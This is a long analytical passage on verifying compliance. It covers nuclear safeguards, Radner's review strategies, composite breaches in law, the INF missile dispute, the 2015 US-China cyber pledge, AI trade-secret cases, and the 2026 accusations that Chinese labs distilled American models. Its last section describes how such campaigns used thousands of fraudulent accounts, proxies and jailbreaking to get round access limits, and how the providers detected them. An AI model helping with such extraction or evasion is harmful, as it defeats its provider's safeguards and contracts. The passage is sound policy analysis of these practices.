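The test is also slow. With the alarm at three standard deviations, a test of the total has a 10 per cent chance of catching the leak after one year and a 29 per cent chance after two. The inspector needs about six years for a 90 per cent chance, and by then more than 36 units have gone. This is far too slow for nuclear material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* points out that the official aim of safeguards is "timely detection", and the IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in seven to ten days, and plutonium oxide in one to three weeks. A three-year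 total can establish that material went missing, but it gives little warning. It also falls short of "effective verification", which required detection in time to deny the violator the benefit of the breach, unless that benefit comes only after years of accumulation.

### A partner whose conduct is hidden

An inspector who finds a leak still has to decide what to do about it, and the other side may change its behaviour once it knows the test. The American economist Roy Radner studied a similar problem between an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent). The principal sees whether the work succeeds but not how hard the agent tries, and success depends partly on luck. If they deal with each other only once, the principal cannot tell laziness from bad luck, and both usually end up worse off than they could be if the principal could trust the agent.

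A principal who deals with the same agent repeatedly can use statistics to monitor the agent. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, showed that if they deal with each other enough times, both can get almost as much, on average, as they would from full cooperation. His result used a relaxed form of equilibrium, in which neither side can gain more than a very small amount by deviating. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, extended the result to relationships with no end, in which people value future rewards less than present ones, and described the "review strategies" that achieve it.

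Under a review strategy, the principal pays the agent the agreed reward for a fixed number of periods and then checks the agent's cumulative results. If they meet the standard, a new review period starts. If they fall short, both sides return to the less cooperative arrangement they would have had in a single dealing, and stay there for a penalty phase before the next review starts. The principal has to choose the length of the review, the length of the penalty, and the standard. Radner compared this to the control charts manufacturers use to monitor quality.

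The strategy has weaknesses that matter for treaties. Suppose an agent who works properly succeeds 80 per cent of the time, and the principal requires 72 successes in 100 periods to allow for bad luck. An average honest agent reaches 72 after about 90 periods and could then idle for the remaining ten. Radner noticed this and saw that it would tempt the principal to end a review early. In his design, the agent deters the principal from doing so by threatening to stop cooperating if the principal departs from the agreed rewards during a review.

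Longer reviews produce better evidence but delay the penalty, and the more the agent discounts the future, the less a delayed penalty deters. Radner's strategies come close to full cooperation only if both sides are patient. In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) found that, under certain technical conditions, the advantage of withholding judgement in this way is small. As the players become more patient, the inefficiency shrinks at the same rate as under strategies based on public signals, where each result immediately affects how the players continue.

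Radner's strategies need no court because each side follows them out of self-interest, so they are a better model for rival governments than an ordinary contract. The American reports on Soviet compliance were a little like Radner's reviews, but they had no standard fixed in advance, and charges from one year could come back in the next. Reagan also abandoned the SALT limits for good, rather than imposing a limited penalty followed by a fresh start. An honest agent will sometimes fail a review through bad luck, which is a reason to keep penalties short and not to treat each failure as proof of bad faith.

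But the model assumes that the principal knows how often an honest agent would fail. Nobody knew how many accidental breaches to expect from a well-meaning Soviet bureaucracy, and without that figure there is no way to tell where to set the standard. The tolerance for nuclear tests was the closest the two governments came to agreeing on a standard.

### When a series becomes one wrongful act

Article 15 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) sets out when several acts become a single breach. The International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that drafted the articles, explains in its commentary that several actions or omissions can together amount to one wrongful act. The General Assembly commended the articles to governments in December 2001 but did not turn them into a treaty.

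Article 15 concerns a series of acts "defined in aggregate as wrongful". The breach occurs when an act, taken with the earlier ones, is enough to constitute the wrong. It then extends back to the first act in the series and lasts for as long as the state repeats the acts. Suppose a trade agreement forbids systematic discrimination against foreign firms. One refused licence is not systematic discrimination, but the fortieth may complete a pattern, and the state is then responsible for discriminating from the first refusal onwards. Until the pattern is complete, the other side cannot claim a composite breach.

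The most important words in Article 15 are "defined in aggregate". The articles deal with the consequences of breaking obligations that come from treaties and custom, so Article 15 applies only if some other rule already forbids the acts taken together. Without such a rule, breaches of unrelated obligations remain separate, however many there are.

This distinction sorts the Reagan administration's charges quite well, although the articles came years later. Several deployments could together break the ABM Treaty's ban on a national defence even if the treaty permitted each of them, so the administration was asking a proper legal question about the "aggregate" of Soviet missile-defence work, however weak the evidence. No rule combined fallout from nuclear tests, coded missile data and a late notice of a military exercise into another violation, though a government could use them as evidence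 of bad faith.

Article 15 sets no number for "sufficient", so the underlying rule has to set one or leave it to judgement. Treaty drafters can also avoid the question by forbidding each small step, as the ABM Treaty did with the rule that the Soviets broke at Gomel. Governments that wanted to forbid the gradual theft of AI technology would face the same choice.

### Carelessness or temptation

Any total of small breaches has to allow for unintended ones. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, American scholars of international agreements, thought that most violations were not deliberate. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states tend to keep their agreements. Governments have limited time for decisions and usually follow an established rule instead of reweighing its disadvantages. They also negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and an official who proposes to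 break one openly has to persuade colleagues who routinely follow it.

Chayes and Chayes did not claim to have proved this. They argued that nobody could measure the general level of compliance, and asked how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Any list of violations has this problem, because it has to be compared with the times the state complied, and there is no obvious way to count those.

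They traced most breaches to unclear treaty language, governments' lack of capacity to comply, and social or economic changes beyond a government's control. They proposed better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each side is doing. They thought a treaty needs an "acceptable" level of overall compliance and need not insist on strict compliance with every rule. They also warned that retaliation can set off further retaliation, and that this risk often outweighs the harm of overlooking minor or "technical" violations.

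Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally good but argued that this revealed little about enforcement. They imagined a school board member who compares two districts' orchestras, finds that both make few mistakes, and concludes that cutting rehearsals did no harm. The orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and may avoid the ones they would be tempted to break. If most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway, states will keep them without the threat of punishment.

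Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's "depth" as the difference between what it requires and what a state would otherwise have done. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. If either breaks the agreement, even modestly, the other suspends it for a time. For a cut of 5 per cent, a suspension of two periods is enough to make cheating unprofitable. As the cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, and even a permanent suspension can support a cut of no more than about 37 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including how much the countries value the future. The cheat must lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, but the punishment need not match the harm done.

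The model assumes that each side can see the other's tariffs, so a modest breach is enough to trigger a response. Piecemeal violations are harder to punish. Ronald Mitchell, a supporter of the Chayes view, noted that states often do not retaliate because the harm from any single violation may not justify it. If that is true of every violation in a series, a state can make a large total gain without facing retaliation. Chayes and Chayes are right about a single incident, but their advice to overlook it can fail if the other side counts on that advice being followed each time. Responding to the total, as a review strategy does, avoids this problem without a dispute over every incident.

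The American-Soviet agreements had no formal means of enforcement, but this doesn't settle the matter in favour of Chayes and Chayes. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai credits Downs and colleagues with showing that both sides expected punishment for a dramatic breach, and that this expectation helped keep some of the agreements working. It would have discouraged either side from building a nationwide missile defence much more than from sending a notice late or counting carelessly.

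### The 9M729 missile

The end of the INF Treaty is a test of both views. The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range above the 500-kilometre limit. According to Arms Control Wonk, Russian officials maintained that the missile's range was not forbidden, despite flight tests that apparently showed otherwise, and that the issue was "technical" and not substantive. Neither the Obama nor the Trump administration accepted this. The United States announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw, Russia followed, and the treaty ended that August.

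The Russian answers are compatible, since a government may deny a breach and add that it would not matter much anyway. But "technical" fits badly, because the INF Treaty was meant to remove every missile of this class. If the 9M729 could fly as far as the Americans claimed, deploying it defeated that purpose. The treaty's limit on such missiles was also zero, so nobody needed to add up several breaches to find a violation. The main dispute was over the missile's range.

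The causes that Chayes and Chayes listed explain little here, if the American account of the range is correct. The treaty gave the limit in kilometres, which left less room for honest disagreement than a phrase like "in an ABM mode". Russia could easily have complied, since it only had to refrain from deploying a missile. Its strategic position had changed since 1987, but that is a motive for leaving or renegotiating a treaty, hardly an administrative breakdown. Chayes and Chayes's account is much better at explaining the treaty's early years, when the Soviets corrected small breaches after the Americans raised them.

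The argument about depth fits the 9M729 better. Michael Krepon, who wrote the Arms Control Wonk essay, points out that the Soviet General Staff deeply disliked the INF Treaty. Under it, the Soviet Union gave up its SS-20 missiles in Asia, which the Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin described as part of the country's defences against China and American bases in Japan and the Indian Ocean. Krepon guesses that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover what Gorbachev had conceded and that President Putin agreed. He calls this speculative, and nothing comparable to Vitaly Katayev's private note on the Krasnoyarsk radar has yet emerged about the 9M729.

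If Krepon is right, ending the treaty was a poor punishment. A threat to withdraw deters only a government that wants to keep the treaty, and Krepon notes that withdrawal left both countries' militaries free to pursue weapons that Gorbachev and Reagan had taken away. The United States would have needed another penalty, or new missiles of its own whose threat to Moscow outweighed the benefit of the 9M729. In the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the United States could withhold the strategic arms treaty that Gorbachev wanted.

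The Trump administration also treated the missile as part of a pattern. Its Nuclear Posture Review of 2018 accused Russia of "rejecting or avoiding its obligations and commitments under numerous agreements". The Heritage Foundation's *Alleged Russian Violations of Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Make New Case* quoted this to support an American withdrawal from the test ban treaty. Reagan had made a similar leap when he inferred from fallout that the Soviets might be insincere about all arms control. The 9M729 is fairly strong evidence of how Russia treats a limit that its generals resent, but only evidence from the test site can show whether Russia conducted forbidden nuclear tests.

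## Recruited researchers and leaked methods, 2008 to 2026

In September 2015 the United States and China agreed that neither government would carry out "cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", or knowingly support it, in order to give companies or industries a commercial edge, according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015). The promise also covered trade secrets and other business information that companies keep confidential. The agreement was not a treaty, but it raised compliance questions much like those in the arms agreements. It is the closest precedent for a no-theft pledge on AI, in which states would commit not to steal commercial AI technology or support its theft.

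The wording was narrow. It bound governments, so a private theft breached it only if a government knowingly supported the theft. The theft also had to be "cyber-enabled", which most readers took to mean hacking, and meant to help companies, which left both countries free to spy for military or political reasons. If Chinese hackers copied the design of an American aircraft, whether they broke the promise depended on whom the theft was meant to benefit. The two presidents also set up a hotline and a ministerial dialogue that would meet twice a year. The dialogue's stated job was to review how quickly and how well each side answered requests for help with malicious cyber activity, which is a smaller task than judging whether the other side had stopped stealing.

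### The fall in break-ins

The American security company FireEye tested the pledge's effect nine months later. Its *Redline Drawn* (2016) reviews activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working in China or for Chinese state interests. FireEye counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) gives monthly figures of more than 70 in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016. FireEye counted each break-in in every month that it remained active, so one month could include more than a quarter of the total.

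Security executives and government advisers took the figures as a sign that China was keeping its word, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye's own analysts were more cautious, because the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The pledge therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have helped to keep the numbers down. In May 2014 the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking. Xi was also centralising the military's hacking units and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends.

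The count also covers mainly FireEye's customers. It leaves out break-ins that victims had not yet found, so the latest months probably look quieter than they were. The count could also fall because hackers became more selective, even if they stole just as much of value. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but more focused.

Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. FireEye listed ten examples but did not report seeing business files leave the network in any of them. In two cases, hackers had packed up files, apparently to take them out. One set concerned navigation software and the other concerned technology for American military projects. FireEye pointed out that navigation technology could serve military and commercial ends equally well. Without knowing who would use the data, its analysts could not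 tell whether the hackers had done what the pledge forbade, although the break-ins themselves were plainly illegal.

American officials had previously accused China only of exploiting the grey area, but in March 2018 the Office of the United States Trade Representative concluded that China was still using intrusions to get at American companies' commercial secrets. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations called this apparently the first official statement that the agreement was not holding, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration says China broke Obama-Xi hacking agreement*. CyberScoop noted that the 215-page document gave no specifics about the incidents after 2015 and came out as the administration was announcing tariffs on China. In July the State Department would say only that it was "monitoring" China's commitment, according to Mitchell (2018), *State Dept. 'monitoring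 China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*. The Justice Department gave more detail that December, when it charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign and said they had worked with the Ministry of State Security.

The evidence suggests that hacking for commercial secrets fell sharply but did not stop, and that the pledge probably did not cause most of the decline.

### What a researcher takes to a new job

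The pledge did not mention recruitment. In 2008 China launched the Thousand Talents Plan, which offered money and laboratories to scientists and engineers abroad if they would work in China, sometimes part-time while they kept their foreign posts. U.S. Senate investigators reported in 2019 that the plan had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. American academics could generally join legally, but hiding their participation from an employer or funder could be a crime.

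A researcher who leaves an AI company may take code or documents such as chip designs and training logs. Both can be copied exactly, and copying usually leaves a trace on the employer's network. The researcher also knows which methods worked, which settings mattered and which promising ideas failed, and this knowledge doesn't need to be written down.

Knowledge of failures can be valuable. Suppose a company has 20 plausible ways to fix a fault in training, only one of them works, and each takes an expensive experiment to test. If it tries them in random order, it will need 10.5 experiments on average to find the right one. Even without bringing any files, a recruit who remembers ten that failed cuts the average to 5.5, and one who remembers the answer cuts it to one.

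American law treats this knowledge differently from a stolen file. A trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that is valuable because others don't know it. Memorising a secret design and redrawing it for a new employer can still be theft, and the results of failed research can be secrets too. But an employee's general skill and experience belong to the employee. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allows judges to restrict someone's new job only on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely because of what the person knows. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

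Researchers could hardly change jobs without these rules, but the rules also allow a company to hire a rival's staff one by one and learn a great deal without breaking any law. A researcher's judgement about what will work is hard to separate from a former employer's secret results, because those results helped to form it.

### The China Initiative

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue trade-secret theft and economic espionage. In one such case, a jury convicted the chemist Xiaorong You of stealing formulas for the coatings inside drink cans to help set up a Chinese company, and a judge sentenced her to 14 years in prison. But prosecutors also charged academics who had not disclosed posts, grants or talent-programme contracts in China, most of whom were not accused of stealing anything.

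| Academic | Main accusation | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Gang Chen, Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Hid Chinese ties from the Energy Department | Prosecutors dropped the charges in January 2022 |
| Anming Hu, University of Tennessee | Hid a Chinese university post from NASA | The jury could not agree; the judge acquitted him in September 2021 |
| Charles Lieber, Harvard | Lied about Thousand Talents; tax offences | Convicted in December 2021; two days already served and six months' home confinement |
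| Feng Tao, University of Kansas | Hid a Chinese university post | Convicted on four counts in 2022; by July 2024 judges had overturned all four |

The prosecutors reasoned much as John Behuncik had in 1978, treating small omissions as a sign of something worse. Their reasoning was weak because American universities had spent years encouraging collaboration with China, and an honest professor of Chinese origin might easily have sat on a Chinese panel, reviewed Chinese grant proposals and advised a Chinese department. In Chen's case, Energy Department officials told prosecutors that the department's forms had not required him to disclose the ties.

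A long list of such links proves little, as an example with invented numbers shows. If an honest professor in this position has an 80 per cent chance of having any one kind of link, and someone secretly passing on technology has a 90 per cent chance, each link multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Five independent links multiply them by only 1.8. If one such professor in 1,000 is passing on technology, more than 99 in 100 of those with all five links are innocent.

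Journalists at MIT Technology Review reviewed the department's cases in December 2021 and found 77, of which 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Nearly nine in ten of the 148 defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate was low partly because many defendants were in China and never came to trial, so it is a weaker guide to the strength of the evidence than the academics' cases are.

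Matthew Olsen, the department's head of national security, ended the initiative in February 2022. He said he had found no sign of prejudice in the decisions to prosecute, but that grouping the cases under one label had created a harmful perception that the department had a lower standard for prosecuting people with ties to China. Once prosecutors had a category for cases with a link to China, the link itself began to look like part of the offence, and the same can happen with other aggregate findings.

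### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, uploaded confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The first indictment, in March 2024, covered more than 500 files, and a second, in February 2025, covered more than 1,000, or about 20 a week. Prosecutors said that he had copied text into a note-taking program on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Over the year, these small uploads came to cover much of a large system, including the designs of Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as a single supercomputer.

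Meanwhile Ding was planning a career in China. A start-up called Rongshu offered him the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document about Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He told Google about neither company, and while he was in China an intern scanned his badge so that he appeared to be in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

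A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts but let the theft counts stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that the evidence could not show such intent or knowledge between May 2022 and April 2023.

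The best evidence of a link to the state was Ding's application to a government-backed talent programme in Shanghai. *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he wrote in it that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". But he applied in late 2023, months after the uploads stopped, so he may have stolen the files to make himself rich and learned only later that a government would pay for them. The application makes an earlier intention somewhat more likely, but the judge was right to want more for a criminal conviction.

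On 1 September Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervision and more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* also reports a $25,000 fine. The usual range for the offence was zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too low. American sentencing rules base the range for theft largely on the financial loss, so the low range suggests the court did not attribute a large loss to the theft, although the US Attorney had called the stolen systems the core of Google's AI capabilities.

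The Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three companies linked to it. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the department accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

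The sanctions law, unlike the espionage statute, reaches companies that knowingly "benefitted from" a significant theft, and it does not require officials to show that a foreign government was involved. China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The judge's ruling does not support so broad a denial, but nobody has proved in court that the theft was a Chinese government operation. Ding's case would therefore not count as a breach of the 2015 pledge, even if "cyber-enabled" covers an employee uploading files he was allowed to open.

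### Suits between companies

AI companies have also gone to court over staff who joined American rivals. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an early engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models shortly after he sold about $7 million of xAI shares. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. A month later xAI sued OpenAI itself, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its employees. As evidence, it cited a series of departures, including those of Li and another engineer whom it accused of taking source code.

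Lin dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but let xAI file an amended one. She found that xAI had described misconduct by some of its former employees but none by OpenAI. A company that recruits many people from a rival will probably hire a few who have copied files, whether it wants the files or not, so even a pattern of departures would not be enough to show that OpenAI wanted them. To connect the hires, xAI needed evidence of OpenAI's own conduct, such as a request for the code or a sign that OpenAI had used it.

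Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving car project before leaving in 2016 to found a company that Uber soon bought. Waymo, the successor to the Google project, sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for shares then worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft and received an 18-month sentence, but President Trump pardoned him before he served it. The case against him, like the suits against Li and the prosecution of Ding, depended on copied files.

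### Insights that spread without theft

Algorithmic insights often spread without theft. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, and anyone could use it. Companies have since become more secretive, but many still publish papers. Some also release open models, whose parameters anyone can download, so others can examine the design directly. Researchers also talk at conferences and to former colleagues. Competitors learn even from a product announcement that a problem can be solved and is worth spending computing power on.

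Reasoning models show how quickly this can happen. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through problems at length before answering, but did not publish the details of the training. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model with similar abilities, and a paper describing how it had rewarded the model for reaching correct answers. Within weeks university researchers were reproducing the effect in small models. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of distillation. Whether or not that is true, DeepSeek's paper made the method available to everyone, including any American company that had not worked it out.

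Measurements of the general speed are indirect. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimated that the best open models matched the leading closed ones after about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The two estimates are hard to reconcile because Chinese companies made many of the best open models, so the result must depend on which models are compared and over what period.

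They also measure how long capability takes to catch up rather than how long an idea takes to spread. A developer may know a method for months before it has enough chips to use it on a large scale, and another may reach the same score by distillation or with its own method. An insight could therefore have spread faster than the lag suggests, or not at all.

Industrial methods also leaked quickly before AI. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American companies in the 1980s and found that rivals typically learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and how it worked within about a year of its development. The information spread through channels including staff changing jobs, technical meetings, suppliers and customers. The fact that a Chinese company learned an American method within a year is therefore poor evidence of theft on its own.

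### What nobody can observe

The known cases give a distorted picture. Investigators find people who copy files or hide foreign posts, because copying leaves records and the posts leave contracts. They have almost no way to find a researcher who tells a new employer over lunch which experiment failed. If the most useful transfers happen in conversation, even a complete list of prosecutions and lawsuits would omit most of what matters. The list could also make theft appear to be growing when only the number of investigators has increased.

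The use of a leaked method is as hard to detect as its transfer. A rival that adopts a method several months after its inventor may have learned of it from a recruit, a paper or a leaked document, or thought of it independently. Copied code can contain errors that reveal its source, but a method that two teams have implemented separately carries no such evidence. Only the rival's internal records could show where it got the method, and courts seldom order a foreign company to produce them.

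Nuclear inspectors can look for removed plutonium by comparing how much a plant should have with how much it has. A company still has an insight after it leaks, so leaks leave no shortfall to add up.

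## Distillation as theft in small pieces, 2024 to 2026

Distillation leaves no shortfall either, since the company that built the copied model still has it. But the copying usually happens through individual requests to that company's servers, which the company logs. In 2026 American AI companies began publishing counts from their logs and accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models through millions of requests, many of which looked harmless individually. The American government then repeated and extended the accusations.

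### How a student model learns from a teacher

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the outputs of a stronger model called the teacher. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, then all at Google, popularised the method in a 2015 paper that Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, cited in her Senate testimony. Their student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible answer. If a teacher that recognises pictures gives "dog" 90 per cent, "wolf" 9 per cent and "lorry" almost nothing, the student learns from a single picture that dogs look more like wolves than like lorries. A customer of a commercial language model usually gets only the text, not the probabilities, so outsiders use a cruder procedure.

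The developer writes or collects prompts in the area it wants to improve, such as programming, sends them to the teacher, and saves the replies. A reply may contain only an answer, or it may include a reasoning trace, the working that a model produces on the way to its answer. Traces are more useful to a student because the answer to a mathematics problem may be one number, while the trace may contain hundreds of steps to imitate. Some American companies therefore hide their models' traces or show customers only a summary.

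The developer then discards replies that are wrong, repetitive or badly written. It can check mathematics against known answers and run code to see whether it works.

Finally, it trains the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the student to reduce the loss

L = −(1/n) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's reply, and p is the probability the student gives each token, given everything before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the sum, compared with 0.7 at a probability of 0.5. After training on enough examples, the student tends to answer as the teacher would, including on prompts that were not in the training data.

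A developer can also use the teacher in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards its better attempts. The teacher can grade the attempts or write the tasks.

Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case of distillation in November 2024, two months after OpenAI released its preview of o1. They selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used the examples to fine-tune Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, reports the case. The team could reuse the examples without paying for o1 again, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was getting repeated use out of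 one expensive query. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original innovation.

### What passes to the student

Someone who steals a model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, has the whole model and can run it once he has the hardware. Distillation does not give the student the teacher's weights, architecture or training method. The Shanghai team had a file of examples, which was useful only because Alibaba had already trained a capable model with 72 billion parameters.

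Reuters concluded that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power, but can transfer selected skills to a smaller system that costs less to run. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the protections that stop the original from helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

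The technique is also ordinary and mostly lawful. Companies distil their own large models to make cheaper versions for customers, and many open models come with permission to train other models on their outputs. Restrictions on commercial models come from contracts. OpenAI's terms limit the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. Anthropic also does not sell access to Claude in China. A laboratory that trained a rival model on answers it had bought under its own name would break a contract, but probably no criminal law. Opening accounts with false identities or stolen credit cards is fraud, whatever the customer does with the answers.

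### The companies' accusations in February 2026

OpenAI began raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it wrote to the House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs automatically and had found ways round its access restrictions, using third-party services that hid where requests came from.

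OpenAI also made a wider but weaker claim that Chinese developers and university laboratories were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" for creating competitors, as The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reported. Such use may also be ordinary research, so the claim describes an opportunity to build competitors without establishing that this was the purpose.

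Others were less careful. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, wrote of stolen intellectual property in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). Yusuf Mahmood, of the conservative America First Policy Institute, told a House committee as fact that DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1, and added that DeepSeek's paper described using external data. External data can come from many places, so DeepSeek's paper is suggestive evidence at most.

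Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these, roughly four-fifths, to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It attributed over 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. That was less than 1 per cent of the total but 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers had used. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

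Dividing 16 million exchanges by 24,000 accounts gives about 670 each. A programmer who works with an AI assistant all day could reach that in a few weeks. A limit high enough for that programmer would therefore have allowed the average account in these campaigns, and with it most of the 16 million exchanges. A stricter limit would make copying require more accounts, but it wouldn't cap the total. At 1,000 exchanges per account, 16 million exchanges need 16,000 accounts. At 100 they need 160,000, but a limit that low would also block the programmer.

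Anthropic gave an example of a prompt similar to those it had seen, asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Thousands of honest customers might send something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts that seemed to work together, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The accounts shared payment methods or sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. The company said it had traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, it said, other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed its findings.

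Anthropic's best evidence of purpose concerned MiniMax. Anthropic detected that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but thousands of unconnected ones would be unlikely to switch that fast and at a time that suited one company's release schedule. As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, these are different kinds of fact, so together they support a much stronger finding than any of them does alone.

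### The White House memo and the joint advisory

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He wrote that the campaigns used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memo was a statement of policy, not a binding order. It told departments to share intelligence with American developers, help them strengthen their defences and look for ways to hold the foreign actors accountable (The Next Web, 2026). The day before the memo, a House committee had approved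 a bill on the subject.

The accusation changed as it spread. Kratsios referred to foreign entities based principally in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Axios called them "China-backed", which implies government support. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) described them as "cracking into" American networks. Kratsios had described people asking a model questions through false accounts, which is dishonest but not a break-in. The Examiner did report his concession that the copiers could not replicate the full capabilities of American models, and analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that he accepted legitimate distillation as an essential part of AI development.

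In July Kratsios was more explicit. He wrote that distillation to make smaller, more efficient models plays "a vital role" in open innovation, but that "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" aimed at stealing American technology was unacceptable. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration was by then accusing Moonshot of copying Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

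The fullest official account followed on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued joint advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

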